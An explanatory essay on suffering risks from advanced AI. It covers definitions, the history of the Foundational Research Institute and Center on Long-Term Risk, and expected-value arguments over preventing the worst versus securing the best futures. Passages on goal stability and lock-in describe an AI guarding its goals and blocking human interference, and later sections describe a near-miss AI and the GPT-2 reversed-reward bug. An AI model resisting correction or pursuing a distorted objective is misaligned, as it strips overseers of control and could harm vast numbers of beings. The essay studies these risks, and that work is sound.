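# Preventing dystopian futures from advanced AI: the case for the priority, cooperation across values, and building a movement

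## What counts as a dystopian future, and who tries to prevent one

Advanced artificial intelligence might make the world far better or far worse than it is now, and people who want to improve the long-term future disagree about which possibility to work on first. A small group of researchers wants to make terrible futures less likely before trying to make excellent ones more likely. Most of them are close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Most give special weight to suffering, and most want to work towards this aim with people whose values differ from their own.

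A dystopian future is a long-lasting future in which very many beings live in severely bad conditions. These beings include animals and possibly digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may be able to suffer, according to some theories of consciousness.

Gloor argued in *Our Mission*, a statement of purpose for a small research group called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), that a future may become dystopian without cruelty, because good intentions can be too weak or lack foresight. His example is the treatment of animals. Attitudes have improved greatly since medieval times, when people tortured animals for public amusement. Yet humans now harm vastly more animals than ever, because advances in veterinary medicine and nutrition made intensive farming efficient, and it spread through supply and demand.

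### S-risks and existential risks

Much of the literature uses a narrower term, s-risk, short for suffering risk. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" means significant relative to the future suffering we should expect, counting only the "action-relevant" part, which people can influence. They exclude the rest because distant galaxies may contain enormous misery that nobody from Earth could ever reach, and including it might make every catastrophe that people can influence look trivial.

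Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, instead use past suffering as the comparison. They define an s-risk as one that would bring severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The two tests can give different answers. If the future holds a trillion times as many minds as Earth ever has, an event could cause more suffering than all of the past and still account for only a small part of future suffering. In most scenarios that researchers discuss, though, both tests give the same answer. Neither test requires the event to be probable. "Risk" here means an unwanted event that may or may not occur, which is one of the standard senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

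The better-known term is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 sorted risks by how many individuals they affect and how badly. In his classification, extinction has "terminal" severity. Sotala and Gloor argue that there is a level beyond this, since people commonly accept that some fates are worse than death. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated conditions such as depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor concede that the patients were mostly judging states they had not lived through. Moving from a patient to a civilization is also only an analogy, but it makes the idea of a future worse than extinction intelligible.

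Three cases show how the terms overlap.

Suppose a pandemic kills every human within weeks and nothing intelligent takes our place. This would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not be a dystopian future or a realized s-risk, because it leaves no large population living in terrible conditions.

Suppose that a world government nobody can overthrow keeps billions of people fearful and ignorant for as long as the species lasts. This future would be dystopian, and also an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose its potential. It might not realise an s-risk, though, if its subjects' suffering is not extreme. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* therefore lists stable totalitarianism as a separate concern.

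Althaus and Gloor describe the remaining case, a future with 10^35 happy individuals to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. There is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but the number of victims exceeds anything in history. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk. It also fits the definition of a dystopian future, although a resident picked at random would almost certainly be happy and might find the label absurd.

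Whether a particular s-risk is also an existential risk can depend on a moral judgement that more information about the scenario would not settle. In *S-risks*, a talk given for FRI, Daniel (2017) introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks but allowed that a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness could be an exception. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard that universe as fulfilling humanity's potential.

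Sotala and Gloor divide the outcomes into three levels of severity. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that their suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", lives filled mainly with suffering outnumber lives filled mainly with happiness at some point in time. If this is still true after counting everyone who will ever live, the outcome is "pan-generational". A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept either of the milder outcomes in exchange for greater happiness elsewhere or later, but would want to avoid a pan-generational one under all circumstances.

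### How an s-risk could come about

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by mechanism.

- **Incidental s-risks** arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal produces suffering as a by-product. The parallel is factory farming, where the cheapest way to meet demand for meat happens to be miserable for the animals.
- **Agential s-risks** arise when someone wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or vengeance, or threatens harm to make an opponent yield. The parallel is the damage done by totalitarian dictators such as Hitler and Stalin.
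- **Natural s-risks** involve suffering that no powerful agent brings about. The parallel is the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals have always endured, repeated on many planets.

Factory farming resembles a dystopian future but doesn't meet Baumann's definition, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude above today's level. Even though the industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, by DiGiovanni's figures, it falls short of that threshold. How suffering is categorized also depends on who causes it. If humans spread wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, the resulting suffering would count as incidental.

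Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. Daniel thinks deliberate cruelty accounts for only a tiny part of the danger, and points out that most wars did not come from a wish to cause suffering for its own sake. Both views are informed guesses, and Baumann warns that his examples together might cover only a small share of s-risks, just as people in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. The historical parallels make the mechanisms credible but don't show how likely any of them is to operate on a cosmic scale.

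### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

People can agree on all of these definitions and still disagree about what to do first. A downside-focused view is a value system that in practice prioritizes making bad outcomes less likely over making good ones more likely, while an upside-focused view in practice puts securing very good futures first. Research on very good futures is rather different from research on s-risks. For example, the essay *No Easy Eutopia* is about how few of humanity's possible futures might come close to the best achievable one.

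Downside-focused views are closely related to suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, above all intense suffering, but the two are not the same. Suffering-focused ethics is purely a moral position. Some versions allow a great deal of happiness to make up for some suffering, while others hold that no amount can make up for the worst kinds. "Downside-focused" describes what a moral position recommends when combined with a forecast of the future. A person who cares mainly about preventing rights violations could therefore be downside-focused too, and someone who leans only slightly towards preventing suffering could be upside-focused if they are optimistic enough.

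The forecast affects a person's priorities through expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone weighs happiness and suffering equally, and thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity survives to build a large civilization. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that this civilization would contain 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and that extinction counts as zero. Raising the chance of survival to 85% is then worth 0.05 × (100 − 1), or 4.95 units. Abolishing all of the suffering, with survival left at 80%, is worth only 0.8 × 1, or 0.8 units. This person should work on survival because there is more happiness to gain than suffering to prevent, even though they consider the two equally important.

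A different forecast can reverse the advice even if the person's ethics stay the same. If the same civilization would contain 60 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, the five-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth 0.05 × (60 − 100) = −2 units, while abolishing the suffering gains 80.

Forecasts of the balance between future happiness and suffering vary enormously. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists privately put the expected ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high, though they also expect the ratio to be above one, and plausibly well above. They add that such ratios mean little until someone specifies how much happiness counterbalances how much suffering, which is a value judgement.

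### Where the idea came from

Brian Tomasik began posting essays on utilitarianism on his website in 2006 and renamed the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering" two years later, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term that became "s-risk". In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which he revised until 2019, Tomasik (2011) put the probability at about 70% that space colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate does not count happiness.

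Tomasik advised people worried about suffering to compromise with those developing space travel rather than campaign against it. He thought that somebody would go ahead anyway, and that those who developed the technology would end up with most of the power. People worried about suffering could support an expansion into space, or at least not obstruct it, in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

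FRI, which started in July 2013, inherited both the worry and this attitude. Gloor described its focus as "effective, robust and cooperative strategies to avoid risks of dystopian futures". The 2016 essay by Althaus and Gloor supplied the standard definition of s-risks, and at the time they knew of no other organisation focused mainly on them. Daniel presented the idea to a wider audience at an effective altruism conference in Boston in June 2017.

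In March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). People had found the old name confusing and grandiose for such a small group, and the staff left "suffering" out of the new one because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on near-term causes (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). In the same year Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which develops suffering-focused ethics and studies how advanced AI or space expansion could lead to worst-case outcomes (EA Forum, *Center for Reducing Suffering*). It too commits to working "in cooperative ways". CLR has since narrowed its scope to addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, the goal stated on its *Research* page.

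### Why AI became the centre of attention

In his essay, Tomasik worries mainly about space colonization and treats AI as one of the forces that might carry it out. Gloor went further in FRI's mission statement, writing that no technology other than AI could have comparably large and lasting effects on the future.

The "large" half is easier to explain. People can copy software, so AI labour can grow far faster than human labour, and a system much more capable than humans might invent the technology for settling space. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. Many of these might be digital, and whoever controls the hardware controls how such minds live. Daniel illustrated this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a technician speeds up an uploaded person so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he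 waits a few seconds. He stressed that the story was fiction and that, with only one victim, it did not depict an s-risk. He also said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. DiGiovanni calls the idea controversial. Both can be right, because saying that artificial sentience is possible in principle is a much weaker claim than saying that the machines people actually build will suffer.

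Whether a dystopian future lasts depends on goal stability. An agent that judges plans by its present goals will usually give a low rating to a plan that changes those goals, because its future self would then stop pursuing them. A capable AI therefore has a reason to protect its goals and pass them on to its successors, and it could do so far more reliably than human societies, whose values drift. If it also outcompeted its rivals and prevented human interference, the result would be lock-in, in which the world enters a state, such as a set of values or a regime, that lasts for a very long time.

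Lock-in matters to the strategy because it may answer the objection that nobody can predict the effects of present actions over millions of years. DiGiovanni argues that if the world is about to enter one of several lasting states, altruists only have to foresee which near-term actions push it towards the better ones. He grants that it may still be very hard to tell which states are dangerous.

The argument from goal stability applies only if advanced AI is an agent with goals it values for their own sake. Gloor wrote of influencing a superintelligence's "goal function", but it is an open question whether today's methods of training language models produce anything so definite. Even if they do not, lock-in remains possible, since a human regime with obedient AI systems might entrench itself.

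AI also differs from other large dangers because the design of a superintelligent system could affect both whether there is a future and how good it is. Daniel observed that preventing a deadly pandemic makes it more likely that there will be a future but, to a first approximation, doesn't change its quality. In his toy example, guaranteeing that a superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction, but it would rule out the s-risks that depend on the system running for longer.

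## Why preventing the worst can come before pursuing the best

The usual argument for putting s-risks first has three premises, which DiGiovanni sets out roughly as follows.

1. Altruists should concentrate on the long-term future, because most of the beings they could help will live there and because people today can predictably make that future better.
2. Reducing intense suffering is a basic moral responsibility, which several credible moral views place among the top priorities.
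3. The most effective way to reduce intense suffering in the long run is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

Dropping any one of these premises leads to a different priority. Someone who doubts that people can influence the distant future might campaign against factory farming today. Someone who gives suffering no priority might try to secure a flourishing civilization. Someone who accepts all of them except the focus on worst cases might try to abolish ordinary pain and disease.

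### Whether anyone can steer the distant future

The problem with the first premise is mostly practical. The probability of an s-risk may depend on details that nobody today can know, so an action meant to help might be about as likely to do harm as good. Philosophers call this cluelessness. It also makes it uncertain whether small improvements will grow over time, because something unforeseen could stop the growth or turn good effects into bad ones.

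DiGiovanni's partial answer is lock-in. The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe two ways it could happen in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could change the long-term future. One is that AI systems permanently enforce a constitution or a regime. Software can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original version, which no human institution can do. The other is that groups divide up space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may keep it indefinitely and govern it by their own values.

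Ordinary politics could influence both. A dictator might secure power for only ten years, use that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and then acquire AI that makes the regime permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, though this is their judgement and not derived from data.

A person could correctly foresee that the world will soon adopt a permanent constitution for AI and still lobby for the wrong clause. DiGiovanni suggests an alternative that requires less foresight, which is to put later generations in a better position to act, since they will know more about the dangers. One way to do this is to promote norms against risking immense suffering. But altruists still have to choose changes that will help their successors rather than hinder them, and the plan fails if lock-in comes before those successors can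 act.

Some of the people who know this work best seem to have lost confidence in it. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) reports that the difficulty of reducing s-risks has led many researchers in the area to conclude that they are "clueless", and cites a 2025 announcement of a leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk. This is strong evidence against the premise, because it comes from people who had good reason to hope otherwise. But it doesn't clearly favour pursuing the best instead, because MacAskill names doubt about whether anyone can influence the distant future as the strongest argument against his own programme of making good futures better.

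### Practical reasons to rank suffering highly

The second premise depends partly on ethics and partly on what a given amount of effort can achieve. DiGiovanni offers several practical reasons that could persuade even someone who gives suffering no extra moral weight.

Few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities are more likely to still be available. Preventing the worst may also be simpler than achieving the best, because a utopia needs many things to go right together, while avoiding a massive increase in suffering might only require preventing a few particular failures. For example, reliably giving a powerful AI system the goals its users intend is a very hard technical problem, but stopping the system from causing s-risks may only require solving parts of it. Finally, severe suffering is bad according to most moral views, even those that differ on what makes a life good. Someone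 unsure which view is right therefore has a reason to choose work that is good according to nearly all of them.

All of these reasons have weaknesses. Work that reduces s-risks can be less neglected than it looks, because people do some of it for other purposes. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarization, which many people try to reduce because they want better government. MacAskill argues that his cause is neglected too, because most people care far more about avoiding a catastrophe in their own lifetimes than about how well things go in the long run. The technical shortcut is valuable only if the parts in question are hard enough that other AI researchers wouldn't solve them anyway. And people who agree that suffering is bad can still disagree about how much happiness people should give up to prevent it.

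### Why the worst outcomes may hold most of the avoidable suffering

The third premise assumes that a fairly small number of causes account for a large share of expected future suffering. Otherwise there would be no particular event to prevent. DiGiovanni compares this to mental illness. If most cases have no common root, someone who wants to promote mental health has to choose among many separate treatments.

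It also assumes that replacing a terrible future with a middling one prevents far more suffering than replacing a middling future with a perfect one. Gloor illustrated this in 2018 with two imaginary futures. In "business as usual", Earth remains the only planet known to contain suffering, and poverty, disease and factory farming continue. In "astronomical suffering", civilization spreads through space and fills it with vast numbers of minds, of whom 90% suffer moderately and 10% severely, with little or no happiness. Gloor assigned each future a probability of 10% and ignored the remaining 80%.

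Suppose, for illustration, that business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% probability, and that the first contains 1 unit of suffering and the second 1,000,000. Turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would remove 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 expected units. Cutting the probability of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9%, with business as usual taking its place, would remove 0.01 × (1,000,000 − 1), or about 10,000 units, which is 100,000 times as much. Lowering that probability by one in ten million would remove about as much expected suffering as creating all those paradises.

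The ratio of a million to one isn't extravagant if space settlement is possible. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10^22, so even a million planets with as much suffering as Earth has now would take up a tiny part of the available space. The 10% probability is much harder to defend, and Gloor didn't offer it as a forecast. He thinks futures as bad as this one are very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would contain happiness too. But the argument still holds at one in a thousand, since eliminating the terrible future would then remove about 1,000 expected units, against 0.1 for the paradises.

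Nobody has ever observed an s-risk coming true. DiGiovanni lists this among the reasons to think s-risks are very improbable, along with the fact that most intelligent agents want something other than suffering. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because agents can cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing other goals, as in factory farming.

Gloor also warns against taking comfort from recent history. The severity of catastrophes may follow a power law, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total harm. If so, we can infer little about the risk from decades without a third world war, because most of the expected harm lies in events too rare to appear in such a short record. He calls this model tentative, and it gives no positive reason to expect a dystopia.

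He also argues that several improbable routes can add up to a serious risk. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a combined chance of almost 10%. The arithmetic is correct, and people do tend to underestimate such combinations. But if each route has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is only one in a hundred thousand, and no historical record shows which figure is closer to the truth.

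Multiplying huge stakes by tiny probabilities can lead to absurd advice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. A person who always maximizes expected value would accept a large, certain loss for a one-in-a-trillion chance of affecting something enormous enough.

One remedy is to put a ceiling on value, so that no outcome is good enough to justify a bet with a tiny chance of success. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that a similar floor exists for bad outcomes. They imagine an "infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system sustain beings in excruciating pain. A version ten times larger seems about ten times as bad, and it could always be enlarged again. A ceiling therefore keeps tiny chances of wonderful futures from dominating decisions, but does nothing about tiny chances of hellish ones. Anyone who accepted a ceiling but no floor would become downside-focused even if they gave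 suffering no special weight, since a chance of more than about one in 10^22 of the very worst future would outweigh everything good. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a difficulty for theories with a ceiling.

Fanaticism is also a problem for the case for pursuing the best futures. If one theory values the best use of resources at a thousand times typical uses, another could value it at ten billion times, and the second theory may dominate the calculation even if it is much less likely. A defender of the priority therefore does better to argue that the worst futures are not extremely improbable, which DiGiovanni treats as an implicit part of the third premise. People routinely insure against one-in-a-thousand dangers, but few would be convinced by a case that depended on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

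**Future people may abolish suffering without help from anyone today.** Health and life satisfaction have improved over time, people have extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, and meat grown from cells may replace animal farming. Designers could also make digital minds happy from the start.

DiGiovanni uses this optimism to support the third premise. If later generations will cure familiar ills, altruists today can leave that work to them and focus on events that might prevent them from doing it. But the same optimism implies that dystopias are less likely, because people who are able and willing to abolish disease would presumably also avoid filling the galaxy with misery. The argument therefore has to assume both that progress is fairly reliable while compassionate people remain in control and that they might lose control. Gloor holds a similar view, expecting most future suffering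 to come from events passing a point of no return and little of it from people who reflected carefully and chose badly. The two assumptions are consistent, but a critic can accept the first and reject the second.

### Counting the happiness at stake

The comparison so far has left out happiness. Turning business as usual into a paradise on Earth also creates joy, and a paradise across many galaxies would create far more. Gloor points out that people with downside-focused and upside-focused views can rank these futures in the same order, with astronomical suffering as the worst, followed by business as usual, a paradise on Earth and a paradise across the galaxies, but disagree about how far apart they are in value. The largest gap is between astronomical suffering and business as usual for downside-focused views, and between the two paradises for upside-focused views.

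A simple inequality shows what decides between them. Suppose an altruist can spend the same effort either on preventing a bad future or on securing a good one. Let S be the amount of suffering in the bad future and H the amount of happiness in the good one. Let w be the weight on suffering, meaning the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Finally, let dD be the amount by which the effort would lower the probability of the bad future, and dU the amount by which it would raise the probability of the good one. If both changes start from a roughly neutral alternative, prevention wins when

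w × S × dD > H × dU.

Suppose someone counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness and thinks that S and H are both 1,000,000. Their effort could either lower the probability of the bad future by 0.1 percentage points or raise the probability of the good future by 0.5 percentage points. Prevention is then worth 10 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000, and promoting the good future is worth 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000, so this person should work on prevention.

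Now suppose the bad future is harder to influence, and the same effort lowers its probability by only 0.01 points. Prevention is then worth 1,000 and pursuing the good future is still worth 5,000, so pursuing the good future now comes first. But if the effort lowered the probability of the bad future by 0.5 points and raised that of the good one by 0.1, prevention would be worth more, at 5,000 to 1,000, even for someone with w = 1.

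The break-even weight is (H ÷ S) × (dU ÷ dD), which comes to 5 in the first case and 50 in the second. People who argue only about the value of happiness are therefore addressing just one of the five quantities. Cluelessness affects two others, dD and dU, because a researcher who can't tell whether their work helps doesn't know whether either is positive.

Real futures will probably mix happiness and suffering, so their value depends directly on w, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness. If 99% of lives are happy and 1% are full of suffering, with equal intensity on both sides, the total value per hundred lives is 99 − w, and the future is good on balance only if w is below 99. Someone with a weight of 10 would give it 89 points out of a possible 100, while someone with a weight of 1,000 would give it −901. Yet nearly everyone would want to help the unhappy 1% if they could do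 so without harming the rest. Only views concerned strongly or exclusively with suffering would approve of a "solution" that removed the happy lives as well.

Gloor estimates that a view is clearly downside-focused if it gives reducing extreme suffering about 100, or maybe 1,000, times as much weight as creating the best happiness that technology could achieve. Below that range, he thinks whether the view is downside-focused depends on its other details.

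He combines this threshold with a forecast that, if civilization spreads through space, a near-ideal future is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures with much less happiness. His first guess was closer to 100 times, but he lowered it because other people are more optimistic. He named developments that might raise the chance of some kind of utopia to as much as 10%, including many countries outlawing factory farming, a far-reaching international agreement on AI, and breakthroughs that make pessimistic AI safety researchers much more hopeful.

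The figure of 40 is Gloor's own judgement. Most of the less happy futures he has in mind are not hellish, so the figure does not mean that hellish futures are 40 times as likely as excellent ones. This may also be why he still asks for a weight as high as 100 despite such a pessimistic forecast.

### The case for the upside

MacAskill starts from how much good humanity could miss. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best future it could realistically achieve.

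MacAskill illustrates this with numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance that humanity survives and, if it does, a future only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all risk to survival. If Surviving were 99% and Flourishing 1%, perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add almost 10,000 times as much as removing the remaining risk.

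These calculations compare two ways of gaining good things, so they don't show that happiness outranks the prevention of suffering. They do make H larger. On this account, a civilization could survive, prosper and satisfy almost everyone in it, and still miss most of the value it could have achieved. MacAskill says that s-risks affect Flourishing too, and that they might be the top priority on some values.

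In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the idea behind the 10% figure, which sounds strange for a future like that. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth or beyond, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds, and then ask how it could still go badly wrong. It might be far too small. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Its people might also misjudge what makes a life go well. They could fill the future with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, when those things matter, or spend resources on rich human lives when only pleasure matters.

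Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this fragility with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Three in four futures score below 0.034, and only about one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Multiplying the factors is an assumption, but it has a parallel in everyday life. Someone with a good job, close friends and severe chronic pain may be much worse off than the average of those three factors would suggest.

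One can escape this conclusion by holding that value levels off, so that a common-sense utopia is already close to the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill find few plausible views that work this way. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe already contains a great deal of value, humanity's contribution is too small for the levelling off to make much difference. If the ceiling applies to humanity's contribution alone, the result depends heavily on how the view combines goods and bads. Suppose it counts them separately and each levels off. In a vast civilization the goods soon approach their limit, but so do the bads, even if they take up only a tiny share of resources. Preventing rare suffering then becomes essential to a great future, even for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. So this part of the upside-focused case gives some support to prioritizing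 the prevention of suffering.

The narrow target also affects dU. If excellent futures require success on many separate questions, making them more likely may be very hard, which fits DiGiovanni's practical argument for prevention. Moorhouse and MacAskill can reply that altruists needn't reach the target to do good. By their definition of value, moving from 10% to 20% of the best feasible future is worth the same as moving from 45% to 55%.

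*Beyond Existential Risk* gives this reply a firmer basis. MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption they call Dichotomy, because the only useful thing to do would then be to move the world from the first kind of future to the second. Their main objection to Dichotomy is that groups with different values will probably divide the resources of space between them. Some may use their share superbly and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. A small increase in the influence of people with better values would then produce a small but lasting improvement.

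They split the benefit of any action into its existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. If the original future is worth 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore reduces expected value by 0.04, although it is the better choice under Maxipok.

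Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, proposes that altruists work instead on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include decisions about the rights of digital beings and the division of space. People who fear dystopias care about the same decisions, so rejecting Maxipok supports their case as well as MacAskill's. But neither side can infer from that rejection whether the next hour of work should go toward improving the best outcomes or preventing the worst.

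The upside would grow further if minds could experience far more happiness than humans do. MacAskill and Assadi note an evolutionary reason for terrible pain to be easier to produce than rapturous joy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but it can almost never gain as much that quickly. Designers of future minds wouldn't face that constraint, so the greatest joy might be as intense as the worst misery. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, though, about whether the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest.

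In draft work that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. He still suspects that work on the upside is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, "although I'm far from certain", because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. In terms of the inequality, he suspects that the break-even weight is above roughly 10.

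MacAskill's weight of 4 to 10 falls well short of Gloor's threshold of 100, so by Gloor's standard it would not clearly make someone downside-focused. The two may be weighing different intensities of suffering and happiness, which makes their figures hard to compare exactly. But if the figures are roughly comparable, someone with MacAskill's weight could accept much of Gloor's pessimism and still reasonably choose to work on the upside.

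## How advanced AI could produce a dystopian future

An AI-driven dystopia requires a source of severe suffering or oppression and conditions that prevent anyone from ending it. Researchers have described four main ways this could happen. People or AIs might use digital minds without caring about their welfare. An AI might pursue a slightly wrong version of good values. A cruel or fanatical ruler might use AI to stay in power. AI systems might also have harmful dispositions, such as spite. In addition, powerful AI systems could cause suffering by carrying out threats against one another. The evidence for these routes varies widely. History has many examples of cruel rulers, and researchers can test language models for malice, but nobody has confirmed that a digital mind exists.

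### Digital minds that nobody looks after

Some AI systems might be able to suffer, and the people running them might not know or care. A company could use millions of these systems to write software, handle complaints or test medicines on simulated patients. Pain helps animals learn what to avoid. If something similar happened inside AI systems during training, the company would cause more of it with every copy it trained.

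The amount of suffering could grow quickly, since software is easy to copy and can run very fast. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, mentions that a digital mind could live through many lifetimes in a few hours.

If AI systems suffer, ordinary feedback might not correct the problem. An injured horse limps and works badly, so even a callous owner has some reason to call a vet, but a suffering AI system might still work well. What it said about its feelings would be hard to interpret, since language models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, and developers can train them to claim feelings or deny them. A firm that changed its methods on suspicion alone could lose customers to firms that didn't. If methods that cause suffering were still common when civilization spread into space, distance and established interests could make them very hard to end.

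The owner could also be an AI. DiGiovanni suggests that an interstellar civilization might exploit minds for large computations, or run detailed simulations of evolution. For example, an AI studying how often intelligent life arises might simulate the history of many planets. If the simulated animals were detailed enough to feel anything, each run could contain hundreds of millions of years of hunger, injury and predation. Bostrom calls harm to minds inside a computation "mindcrime".

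*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) offers some evidence on how careful people would be with digital minds. It reports a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, conducted in February and March 2025. Several questions told them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant expected companies to produce 65% of the digital minds in existence ten years later. The median estimate of the share that humans would have created on purpose was only 37%, but opinion was sharply divided, with one large group answering almost none and another nearly all. Many expected fast growth. The median estimate was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for good and bad experiences as a billion humans, and participants broadly thought the public would underestimate that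 capacity. At the time, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds and of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged they might arise.

These are guesses about how people would behave towards beings that may never exist. The argument fails at its first step if the machines people actually build can't suffer. Rethink Priorities (2026) has tried to estimate how many AI systems will soon have traits that seem, at first sight, to call for moral consideration, but a system could have those traits and feel nothing.

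The comparison with farming also fails because digital suffering might be easier to prevent. A farmer can't switch off a chicken's capacity for pain, but a developer who found the source of a system's distress might be able to remove it easily from every copy. If so, even slight concern for digital minds would prevent most of the harm. Developers would first need to know which systems suffer and why, and no accepted test exists. This route to dystopia depends less than the other three on people having bad intentions, but more on assumptions about consciousness.

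### An AI that almost shares human values

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI good values that almost succeeds and, for that reason, turns out worse than a complete failure. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with minds might kill everyone and then fill space with machinery, and if the machinery felt nothing, nobody would be left to suffer. An AI that cares about minds would want to preserve them or create more, so a mistake about what is good for them could affect an enormous number of beings. Tomasik has written about this danger as "slightly misaligned" AI.

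Imagine that designers want an AI to protect human life, and that it learns to value survival but gives no weight to how survival feels. It cures diseases and prevents wars, so everyone trusts it with more power. Later it refuses to let anyone die, including people in permanent agony, and creates billions more people in the same condition because each living person satisfies its goal. An AI with no interest in humans would not have done this. Such a near miss, in which the designers almost succeed, therefore requires them to get several difficult things right, including making the AI able to recognize a human life and motivated to protect it.

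Progress in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could increase this danger before reducing it. In an invented example, a good outcome is worth 100 units of happiness, a plain failure 0, and a near miss 100 units of suffering. At first the chances are 19% for the good outcome, 80% for plain failure and 1% for a near miss. Better alignment techniques change them to 45%, 50% and 5%. The expected value rises from 18 to 40 for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but falls from 9 to −5 for someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily. If the chance of a near miss rose only to 2%, both would welcome the better techniques. Whether they disagree therefore depends on how often imperfect attempts at alignment end in near misses, which nobody has measured.

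Near misses have a small precedent. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. One part of the training objective rewarded good ratings, and another kept the writing close to natural language. A programming error reversed the first part but left the second effectively intact. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

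Unlike most bugs, this one left the system working well, but towards the opposite of its intended goal. This was possible because the ratings contained detailed information about what people disliked. A powerful AI with an accurate model of human welfare would contain similar information, and a reversed sign could in principle lead it to use that information to make people miserable.

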